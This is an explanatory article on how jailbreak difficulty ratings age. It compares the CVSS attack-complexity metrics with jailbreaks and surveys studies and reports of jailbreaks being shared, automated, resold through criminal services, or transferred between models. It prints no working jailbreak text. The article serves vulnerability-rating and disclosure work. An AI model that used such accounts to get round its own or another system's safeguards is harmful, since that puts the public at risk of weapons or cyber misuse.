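# Why jailbreak difficulty ratings go stale as attacks are automated and shared

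## What a jailbreak is and what a difficulty rating measures

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer meant it to refuse. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can explain chemistry, biology or computer security, and their developers try to stop them from helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. People have found jailbreaks since the early days of ChatGPT. Because some matter far more than others, developers have begun to rate them on scales modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the rating measures how hard the attack is to carry out. That part can become outdated within days, once someone posts the technique online, builds it into a tool or finds that it works on other models.

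### Safeguards and what gets past them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defines safeguards against misuse as the technical measures developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. In practice, developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model itself to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block them when a request or an answer looks harmful. They may limit who gets access, and they search usage records for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists much the same layers.

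A classifier has to use little compute because it runs on everything users type. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage solution. A probe that needs very little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it works). Anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Together, the two stages add about 1% to the computing cost.

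Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, so the developer has to choose where to draw the line. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately has its classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, users have some reasonable questions refused, but an attacker who gets just past the line reaches only requests that are nearly harmless.

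Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak obtains something in the safety margin, or slightly into ambiguous territory, that the developer had blocked mostly out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the attacker only one specific kind of harmful help, and the attacker has to start again for the next task. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The best-known early example is "Do Anything Now", text from ChatGPT's first months that users could attach to almost any forbidden question.

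There is no common threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, uses the word for a text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) grades universality by whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field or for many across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, ask for consistent success over "a wide variety of harmful queries". A technique that works for every hacking request but no biology request would count as universal on Anthropic's wording and fall in the middle of the CNAS scale. A claim that someone has found a universal jailbreak, or that nobody has, means little unless the threshold is stated.

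People also disagree about which layer of safeguards an attacker has to beat. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one. The spokesperson said the researcher had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, but the classifiers guarding against the gravest misuse run separately and were still in place. That distinction is fair, since a jailbreak has to end in help that the safeguards as a whole should have stopped. But a safeguard can also trigger without stopping the attacker. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers triggered safeguards on all four, including denials, removed content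 and suspended accounts, and got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a usable attack plan in under 12 hours.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of how well a jailbreak works is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that get a harmful answer. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and each request gets a harmful answer exactly once. The jailbreak's success rate is 100% by request but 10% by attempt.

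The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt". For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, the figure was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These numbers are low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, which they rarely are, a 5.7% chance would become roughly an even chance after twelve tries, although account monitoring makes that many tries risky.

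A success rate also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. *JailMeter* (2026) attributes unreliable success rates to inconsistent criteria and noise in the responses. It counts a success only when the answer both takes up the malicious intent and answers the original question completely. Under a looser rule, a rambling reply with a few alarming words would pass. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

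### Harm, difficulty and likelihood of use

Discussions of jailbreaks tend to conflate how harmful the output is, how hard the attack is, and how likely anyone is to use it. A success rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers are, and harmful answers can come from easy or hard attacks.

Some published jailbreak scores don't measure the attacker's effort. The 1-to-5 severity score in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) rates only the harm, from a borderline response to an extremely dangerous one, so a jailbreak that took one sentence can score the same as one that took a month. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide for 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, ranks techniques from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the results are.

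The draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 rates what an attacker gains separately from how easily an attacker can obtain and use the technique, with two axes for each. Anthropic notes that a finding can be high on one axis and low on another. A jailbreak that provides expert help with sabotage after weeks of skilled prompting is very harmful but hard to carry out. One that makes a chatbot swear is easy and nearly harmless, and probably far more people use it.

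How likely a jailbreak is to be used depends partly on its difficulty, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. It also depends on who wants the output and what else they could use. A criminal has little reason to use even an effortless jailbreak if an unguarded tool gives the same help. Determined groups may be willing to attempt difficult ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A difficulty rating doesn't measure motive, so anyone who wants to predict misuse needs another source for that information.

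Developers need ratings to decide which of many incoming reports to deal with first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support public reporting schemes but warn of significant overheads in managing them. Bounty programmes need a rating, or at least a threshold, to decide which submissions to accept. Governments need one to decide whether to step in. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak whose severity Anthropic disputed, and the company wrote afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

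Interested parties do much of the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports against their own, often unpublished, rubrics, and that a finding rated most severe at one company might be rated minor at another. They add that developers have a reason to mark findings down, because a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest too, since both have submitted findings to developers or run an organisation that does, but the incentive they describe is real enough. One way to address it is a shared scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system that factors in how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

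### Discovery cost and reuse cost

An attack's difficulty can mean two things, because finding a jailbreak takes different work from reusing one. Discovery difficulty is the time, skill and money needed to find a working jailbreak for the first time. Reuse difficulty is what a later attacker needs to obtain and run a jailbreak that someone else found. The discovery work is done once, by the finder, while the reuse work falls on every later attacker.

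If discovery costs *D*, each use costs *r*, and *n* attackers use the jailbreak, the average cost per attacker is *D*/*n* + *r*. The figures below are invented, with *D* at $10,000 and *r* at $5.

| Attackers using the jailbreak | Share of discovery cost | Reuse cost | Average cost per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5 | $10,005 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $5 | $1,005 |
| 100 | $100 | $5 | $105 |
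| 1,000 | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $5 | $6 |

The average cost falls towards the reuse cost but never below it, and no individual attacker necessarily pays the average. If the finder gives the jailbreak away, every later attacker pays $5. If the finder sells it, the price becomes part of the buyer's reuse cost.

The success rate enters through *r*. If each attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, and we again assume attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a success costs *c*/*p*. A $5 attempt that nearly always works costs about $5 per success. If a new classifier stops 99 attempts in 100, a success costs $500 on average, and the developer has about a hundred chances to detect the attack through monitoring.

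Tests of real models usually measure either how hard a jailbreak is to find or how hard it is to reuse, and it is not always obvious which. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures the difficulty of finding one by reporting what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The industry consortium MLCommons built its jailbreak benchmark from attacks that were already public, so a poor result there means that reuse is easy. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that this Chinese model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% when they reused one short text. The attack is therefore very easy for someone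 who has the text, but these percentages don't measure how hard the text was to find.

### How a rating goes stale

A rating is stale if it was right when the assessor gave it but no longer matches the effort and resources an attacker needs. A stale rating is different from one that was wrong from the start or one that is disputed, and a rating can go stale even if the assessor did everything properly.

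Sharing is the clearest reason difficulty ratings go stale. The CNAS proposal includes an axis for it, called diffusion. At the low end, only a single sophisticated team can produce the jailbreak. Further along, groups trade methods, then the technique is published openly, and finally a finished prompt is published. The jailbreak itself stays the same, but the cost of obtaining it falls, sometimes from thousands of dollars to almost nothing once people can find it with a web search.

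Automation reduces the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that automatically refines an attack using only the target system's responses, and CNAS credits it with starting a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September, covers AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. If a machine can do in an afternoon what took a specialist weeks, a rating of "requires weeks of specialist work" is out of date, even for jailbreaks that nobody has published.

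A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another model or a later version. The attacker then needs little or no extra work to find a jailbreak for the second target. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model unchanged. A tester who assumed that every attacker had to start from scratch would have overrated the new model's safeguards from the day it launched.

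Defenders make jailbreaking harder again. After the Fable 5 report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Stronger safeguards can also make many old techniques ineffective at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in red-teaming of a guarded model, none of the successful attacks used the established universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models, although that prototype also refused far too many innocent requests. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, though every system they tested remained vulnerable. Sharing helps defenders too, since members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange collections of known jailbreaks.

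A rating can therefore become too high or too low, and a developer can cause this with a change that isn't a response to any attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised its biology classifier after launch to block fewer harmless requests. The revision may or may not have made any jailbreak easier, but a rating from launch week applies to the earlier system. AISI advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, and the same reasoning applies to the ratings of attacks on those safeguards.

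In the earlier invented example, an assessor correctly rates the $10,000 jailbreak "hard" on the day a researcher reports it. A month later the text is on a public forum. The rating still describes the cost of finding the jailbreak, but the next person can use it for $5, or 1/2,000 of that cost. Then the developer ships a patch that stops the text from working, and the next attacker faces a new discovery cost that nobody has measured yet. A developer comparing two sets of safeguards probably wants the discovery cost, while an official deciding whether to act this week needs to know what the attack costs this week. A single rating cannot serve both unless it comes with a date and a note of whose cost it describes, the finder's or the next attacker's.

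## How CVSS scores attack complexity

CVSS deals with aging ratings by separating the properties of a software flaw that should stay the same from the circumstances that change. It puts attack difficulty among the properties that should stay the same, which works for many software flaws but works poorly for jailbreaks.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an American non-profit, owns CVSS. It released version 3.1 in June 2019 and version 4.0 in November 2023. Version 3.1 is easier to check by hand because its score comes from a short formula.

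### The parts of a score

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* sets out three groups of metrics. The base metrics describe the flaw itself, including how an attacker reaches it, how complex the attack is and what damage it does. The temporal metrics, which FIRST renamed threat metrics in version 4.0, cover circumstances such as whether anyone has written code that exploits the flaw. The environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score for its own systems, so a bank might lower the score of a flaw in a server behind a firewall.

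Only the base metrics are required, and FIRST defines them as constant over time and across users. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS special interest group that maintains the standard, explains why. A vendor may not know how its customers use a product, and threats change, so the vendor scores the flaw once, assuming a reasonable worst case. Customers then add what they know about their own systems and current attacks. This also keeps scores comparable, because scores from different months would measure different things if vendors revised base scores whenever an exploit appeared.

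Attack Complexity is a base metric with two values, Low and High. In version 3.1, it covers "conditions beyond the attacker's control that must exist" before the attack can work. Complexity is Low if there are no such conditions and the attacker can expect repeatable success. It is High if the attacker first has to put in "some measurable amount of effort". FIRST's examples of that effort include gathering details of the target's configuration, defeating advanced protections, getting into a position to intercept network traffic, and winning a race condition, which means hitting a brief moment when the software is vulnerable, often by trying repeatedly.

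The analyst must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, so the CVSS score leaves out the effort of finding it. A footnote to the High value reads, "no comment is made regarding the amount of effort required". Attack Complexity records only whether an attacker who knows about the flaw still has work to do, so an hour of work counts the same as a year.

### A worked example

Suppose a remote attacker can make a web server disclose its administrator's password, but only by winning a race condition. An analyst would record each base metric as a short code. The attack works over a network (AV:N), and its complexity is High because of the race condition (AC:H). The attacker needs no privileges on the server (PR:N) and no action by another user (UI:N). The damage stays within the vulnerable component (S:U), with a serious loss of confidentiality (C:H) but none of integrity (I:N) or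 availability (A:N).

FIRST assigns a constant to each value and multiplies four of them to get the exploitability part of the score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

For this flaw, the exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221. The impact part, when the flaw affects only confidentiality and the damage stays within the component, is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Their sum is 5.816, which the formula rounds up to 5.9, a "Medium" score.

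If Attack Complexity were Low, its constant would be 0.77 instead of 0.44. Exploitability would rise to 3.887 and the total to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, a "High" score. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the same score to a version of this flaw where one trivial request reveals the password.

The temporal score is the base score multiplied by up to three more constants. One of them, Exploit Code Maturity, reflects how developed the exploit code is. The table shows its effect when the other two, which cover patches and confidence in the vulnerability report, stay at 1.

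| Exploit Code Maturity | Constant | Score with AC:H | Score with AC:L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven: no exploit code, or only a theory | 0.91 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Proof-of-Concept: code that may need a skilled attacker's changes | 0.94 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Functional: code that works in most situations | 0.97 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| High: reliable, widely available tools; also the default | 1.00 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

None of the temporal constants exceeds 1, so this layer can lower the base score but not raise it. FIRST's specification says that a simple-to-use exploit kit would increase the score, which can mislead readers because the kit only removes an earlier reduction. The hard flaw's score rises from 5.4 to at most 5.9 as its exploit develops from a theory into a ready-made tool. It would need a constant of about 1.27 to reach 7.5.

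CVSS scores can put flaws in an odd order of priority. An easy flaw that nobody has exploited scores 6.9, one point more than a hard flaw for which anyone can download a working tool. A security team that works down a list of scores would patch the unexploited flaw first.

An organisation can get round the ceiling with an environmental metric called Modified Attack Complexity. Setting it to Low would bring the hard flaw's score to 7.5, and FIRST allows modified metrics to raise a score. But FIRST designed these metrics to reflect differences between one organisation's systems and the usual set-up. Using them to record the release of a tool would stretch that purpose, and every organisation would have to make the change itself.

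Whether a High attack complexity value should permanently lower a flaw's score depends on the flaw. If the attacker must obtain a different secret for each target, a downloaded tool doesn't remove that work, and High is still the right value. If the hard part was finding a way past a standard protection, the person who wrote the tool may have done that work for everyone. A published jailbreak is like such a tool, because anyone who copies the text also gets its author's way past the safeguards.

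### Whether a jailbreak is a loss of confidentiality

Applying the same calculation to a jailbreak requires a debatable judgement about whether confidentiality was lost. In CVSS, confidentiality means that only authorised users can obtain information. If a jailbreak gets a model to give restricted advice about biological weapons, an analyst could argue that the model disclosed information its safeguards were meant to withhold. But the developer hasn't lost a secret of its own, some of the information may be in libraries, and the people in danger are neither the developer nor its customers.

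The analyst's choice of impact rating affects the score more than Attack Complexity does. If the analyst finds no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the jailbreak's base score is 0. If the analyst finds a low loss of confidentiality, an easy jailbreak scores 5.3 and a hard one 3.7. If the loss is high, they score 7.5 and 5.9. Analysts who agree that a jailbreak is easy can therefore still score it 0, 5.3 or 7.5.

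CVSS 4.0 lets an organisation record possible injury to people, but FIRST ties this to a loss of integrity or availability, so harmful advice from a model that is otherwise working normally doesn't fit well there either.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) acknowledges that the old High value for attack complexity covered very different attacks. Some software moves its data around in memory so attackers cannot predict where it is. Getting past that protection takes far more skill than repeating an attack until the timing works, yet in version 3.1 both lowered the score by the same amount.

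FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only what an attacker must do "to actively evade or circumvent existing built-in security-enhancing conditions". A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions, such as race conditions, that arise from how a system runs rather than from deliberate defences. FIRST also states that Attack Complexity does not depend on how long an attack takes or how many attempts it needs.

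Splitting Attack Requirements from Attack Complexity has a limited effect on the score. Version 4.0 replaces the old formula with a lookup table and some interpolation. To build the table, the CVSS Special Interest Group (SIG) sorted about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 sets, asked experts which sets were more severe, and ranked them with the Elo method used for chess players. Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements share one category with two levels, and the more severe level applies only when both metrics have their easiest value. In an example from the SIG, changing Attack Complexity from Low to High lowers the score from 8.7 to 7.7, and then adding an attack requirement leaves it at 7.7.

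FIRST cut the temporal metrics to one, now called Exploit Maturity. Its highest value, Attacked, applies if anyone has reported an attempt to exploit the flaw, successful or not. It also applies if a toolkit makes such attempts simpler, even one that circulates privately. Proof-of-Concept means exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack or such a toolkit. Unreported means analysts know of none of these. If an analyst enters nothing, the value defaults to Attacked.

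So the layer can still only lower a score. FIRST designed it this way in response to complaints that many base scores were too high. But the reduction can be much larger than in version 3.1, where Exploit Code Maturity could lower a score by about 9% at most. In another of the special interest group's examples, entering Unreported lowers a score from 5.4 to 2.0.

Version 4.0 also introduced Automatable, which records whether attackers can reliably automate an attack across many targets, from finding the targets to exploiting them. Of all the CVSS metrics, it comes closest to describing a jailbreak that someone has built into a tool. But it belongs to a new group of supplemental metrics, which are optional and never change the score. It also covers the automated use of a known flaw, not automated searches for new jailbreaks.

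Attack Complexity can also affect other ratings. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) uses CVSS metrics to derive part of the "automatable" value in SSVC, a scheme that sorts flaws by the response they need. The value is yes only if the attack works over a network, needs no action from another user and has Low complexity. By that rule, a jailbreak rated High complexity would count as not automatable even after someone had automated it.

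### How often people fill in the layer that changes

In FIRST's defense, CVSS has a separate set of metrics for facts that change, and FIRST tells people to use it. Its guides to both versions warn against using base scores alone to assess risk. For version 4.0, it recommends updating threat information automatically and as often as possible. It also asks publishers to label a version 4.0 score "CVSS-B" if it contains only base metrics.

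The default value is also cautious. According to the CVSS SIG, only 3 to 5% of the flaws in the public catalogue have known exploits, but the calculation assumes a working exploit until someone enters other information. Releasing an exploit therefore can't by itself make an unadjusted score too low. The problem is Attack Complexity, which keeps lowering the score after the exploit has removed the difficulty.

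In practice, the defence depends on people filling in the threat metrics. There is little evidence on whether they do, and most of it is old. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which many organisations use for their scores, typically provides only base scores. *CVSS-BERT* (2021) describes the temporal and environmental metrics as rarely used in practice but gives no count. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021) left temporal scores out of its analysis because no extensive database of them existed.

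*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users in the winter of 2020–21 and found that 55% used temporal or environmental scores at work and 70% would like to. That is much more than "rarely", but it counts people who use either kind of score, so it doesn't show how many scores carry up-to-date threat information. The respondents were also volunteers, many of them probably recruited through security mailing lists, online forums and news articles, and half considered themselves advanced or expert users, so these scores may well be used less in ordinary practice. The survey covered version 3.1, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for version 4.0.

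Wunder and colleagues also asked 59 of the participants to rate some of the same flaws again nine months later, and 68% of them gave a different severity. A score can change without any change in the flaw, so a changed score is weak evidence that an attack has become easier or harder. The researchers did not test how consistently people rate Attack Complexity, because it depends heavily on context and explaining the context of each flaw would have made the survey too long.

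After the release of version 4.0, Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the NVD programme, said in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* that organisations tend to rely only on the base metrics, and called this incorrect. Rules can also encourage organisations to treat a score as a fixed threshold. For example, FIRST notes that merchants who process credit cards have had to show that none of their systems contains a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more.

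The standard also sets no timetable for updates, which the CVSS SIG leaves to each organisation. *SecScore* (2024) points out that the exploit maturity value changes only when an expert updates it, although the chance that someone has a secret exploit tends to grow with time.

Jailbreaks also do not fit the division of labour behind CVSS. When thousands of companies run the same vulnerable software, each has its own reasons to find out whether attackers are using the flaw. A chatbot's developer is usually both the vendor and the operator, so its customers cannot patch the model or see the usage records that might reveal attacks. Outsiders can notice a jailbreak on a forum, but only the developer has all the information needed to update the threat metrics.

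### Existing scales applied to 56 attacks

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested how well existing vulnerability scoring systems distinguish between attacks on language models. It used 56 attacks from research papers and practical demonstrations, eight of each of seven types. Two of the types were white-box jailbreaks, which require access to the model's internals, and black-box jailbreaks, which don't. The others included prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and model extraction, where an attacker tries to steal a model.

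They scored every attack with four systems: CVSS, SSVC, DREAD (which combines ratings such as damage and reproducibility) and the OWASP Risk Rating (which combines likelihood and impact). They estimated that scoring everything by hand could have taken months or years. Instead, they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rate each factor independently, averaged the three ratings, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves.

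The scores varied little across the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured the spread of DREAD and OWASP scores with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For CVSS and SSVC, whose values are categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value. They concluded that fixed sets of values like those in CVSS distinguish poorly between attacks on language models and that more general factors do better.

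The result is plausible for jailbreaks of hosted chatbots because these attacks normally go over a network, require no more than an ordinary account and need no help from another user. Three of the four factors in the version 3.1 exploitability formula are therefore much the same for every jailbreak, so the formula separates easy jailbreaks from hard ones mainly by Attack Complexity, which has only two values.

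Still, low variation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The attacks might be about equally severe, and averaging three ratings tends to pull extreme values towards the middle. Using language models as raters is another weakness. To check them, Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the models' ratings with official ones for nine software flaws. The models matched every CVSS value for seven of the flaws and every SSVC value for only one. They got Attack Complexity right for all nine. But the official CVSS scores had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. New attacks on language models have no official scores, so the models may not rate them as accurately.

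Two of the mismatches bear directly on stale ratings. In both, the official SSVC rating listed the flaw as actively exploited, while the models rated it as having only a proof of concept. Mansour Bahar and Wazan explain that the flaws had become less active since the official rating. They may be right, but errors by the models could also have produced these mismatches.

### Where Attack Complexity fits a jailbreak badly

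FIRST's wording in CVSS version 4.0 can be used to support either a High or a Low attack complexity rating for a jailbreak text that anyone can copy from a public forum. An assessor could rate it High because the attack depends on evading safeguards that exist to stop it, or Low because the attacker pastes in the text without adapting it and can expect it to work repeatedly.

If evading a safeguard is enough to rate attack complexity High, then practically every jailbreak is High, since all jailbreaks evade safeguards, and the metric no longer separates easy ones from hard ones. If instead a ready-made text makes the complexity Low, the rating depends on whether someone has already written and shared that text. The rating would then change over time, which a base metric is not supposed to do.

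Jailbreaks are also hard to score because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. In version 3.1 this looks like High complexity, because the attacker cannot succeed at will. In version 4.0 the number of attempts no longer counts towards Attack Complexity, and the closest match is an attack requirement, because the randomness resembles a race condition. FIRST also assumes that an attack will always fail if the attacker does nothing to overcome the defences, but even direct requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro occasionally got harmful help.

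Neither version records how often an unreliable attack works, though this determines how many attempts an attacker needs, on average, for each success. An assessor could give the same Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements values to a jailbreak that works half the time and one that works once in a thousand attempts.

CVSS can account for defences that improve. FIRST allows separate base scores for different versions of a product. In its example, a flaw has Low attack complexity on an old operating system and High on a newer one with better protection. This works because each version has a name and some people still run the old one. It could work for AI models that people download, since a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it.

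A hosted model may have no fixed version in this sense, because its developer can change the safeguards without renaming the product or telling users. FIRST also requires a publisher who gives only one base score when several apply to give the highest. This is sensible for ordinary software, because someone may still be running the weakest version. But an assessor who counted a hosted model's past configurations as versions would keep publishing the weakest one's score after the developer had replaced it everywhere.

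## How jailbreaks are shared, sold and reused in practice

How fast a difficulty rating goes stale depends on how quickly jailbreaks spread, how long they keep working and how easily later attackers can get them. Researchers have collected public jailbreaks dating back to ChatGPT's first weeks, and security companies have tracked criminals who sell jailbreaks or build them into tools.

### The first year of shared jailbreaks

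Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, recorded the jailbreaks people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites for sharing prompts and two existing datasets. They found 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 that the platforms' users had identified as jailbreaks. Three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

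Many of the 1,405 texts were variations on each other. Shen and colleagues sorted them into 131 groups of similar texts, which they call "communities", based on how many characters must change to turn one text into another. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine texts. On average, each of these small groups came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days, while each of the 11 larger groups came from 24 accounts, appeared in seven sources and lasted 208 days.

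Shen and colleagues' tests only partly support their suggestion that people spread and adapt the jailbreaks that work, while the others disappear. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, jailbreaks from the large groups had an average success rate of 69%, against 64% for a sample from the small groups. Many obscure jailbreaks worked about as well as famous ones, so popularity is a poor guide to which jailbreaks are dangerous.

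These averages also make the jailbreaks look stronger than they were. The 390 test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, including political lobbying and legal advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks' effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the success rate was 5% without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, and anyone who found it in that time could use it without any skill.

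Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 posted only once, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most productive was a Discord account that refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models came out.

Until August 2023, most shared jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, but from September, more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts. Some users of these sites packaged a jailbreak with a model, so visitors could use it without copying the text.

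Jailbreaks reached the websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one group of texts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which members asked each other not to post the texts publicly, to avoid detection. An assessor who dates a jailbreak's spread from its first public post could be several months late.

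### How jailbreaks changed over ten months

Privacy restrictions keep most researchers from seeing people's conversations with chatbots, which would be the best source for studying how jailbreaks change. As a substitute, Piet, Chow and colleagues built a dataset for *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations, but most of the jailbreak traffic is simulated.

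To simulate it, they used 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. They drew ten a day for 300 days, assuming that half of attackers are novices who pick the jailbreaks with the most votes overall, and half are experienced users who pick those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 jailbreaks came mainly from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 of its entries and kept about a third, because they wanted universal jailbreaks, which they define as texts that a user can combine with any harmful request. Many of the rest were role-play stories with a single purpose. The count of 1,405 jailbreaks therefore probably includes many that a later attacker could not reuse for anything else.

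Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained it every week on labels it had generated itself, without any new human labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels. The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually. If an entirely new kind had taken over in a week, the detector could have labelled it harmless and then been retrained on that error.

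In this dataset, an unchanged defence became less effective over months rather than days, which is some evidence that not every rating expires within a week. But this result applies only to handwritten, single-message jailbreaks whose users were not trying to evade the detector. Piet and colleagues excluded automated attacks because they considered them costly, dependent on expertise and less common, and those reasons have weakened since 2023. The dataset also cannot show how quickly a new jailbreak becomes popular, because it dates each one from the day its votes peaked.

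### From a forum post to a product

By 2026, criminals were turning jailbreaks into products. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL™ Insights*, describes how a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim did this in about three months. On 13 March, Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. On 21 June, Trim returned with an automated tool, built around a jailbroken Claude model, that searches websites for security flaws.

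Someone following the guide in March had to understand the techniques and adapt them, while someone using the tool in June only had to enter a web address. By June, a rating that assumed a skilled attacker would have been out of date for anyone with access to the tool. Still, much of this account rests on Trim's own boasts, and Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells security products. The case shows that someone packaged a jailbreak, but not that many criminals bought it, since Trim was giving the first 50 testers free access and looking for partners to make money from the tool.

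The rest of Trim's tool was fourteen scanning programs, many well known among security testers. Other sellers have also combined mainstream models with free software. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a service called Xanthorox ran on several commercial models, including Google's Gemini, connected through four open-source projects. Its sellers had advertised it as a custom AI that ran on their own machines.

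A service like this makes jailbreaking easy for its customers, but it gives the model's developer a single target to shut down. When Google disabled the accounts behind Xanthorox, anyone who had relied on it for access to Gemini had to find another method. The difficulty of a packaged jailbreak can therefore fall for months and then rise again in a day.

Some of these services operate openly. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot for criminals that anyone can find through a Google search. It has a public page with five price levels and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, so customers can type a question without having to see the jailbreak.

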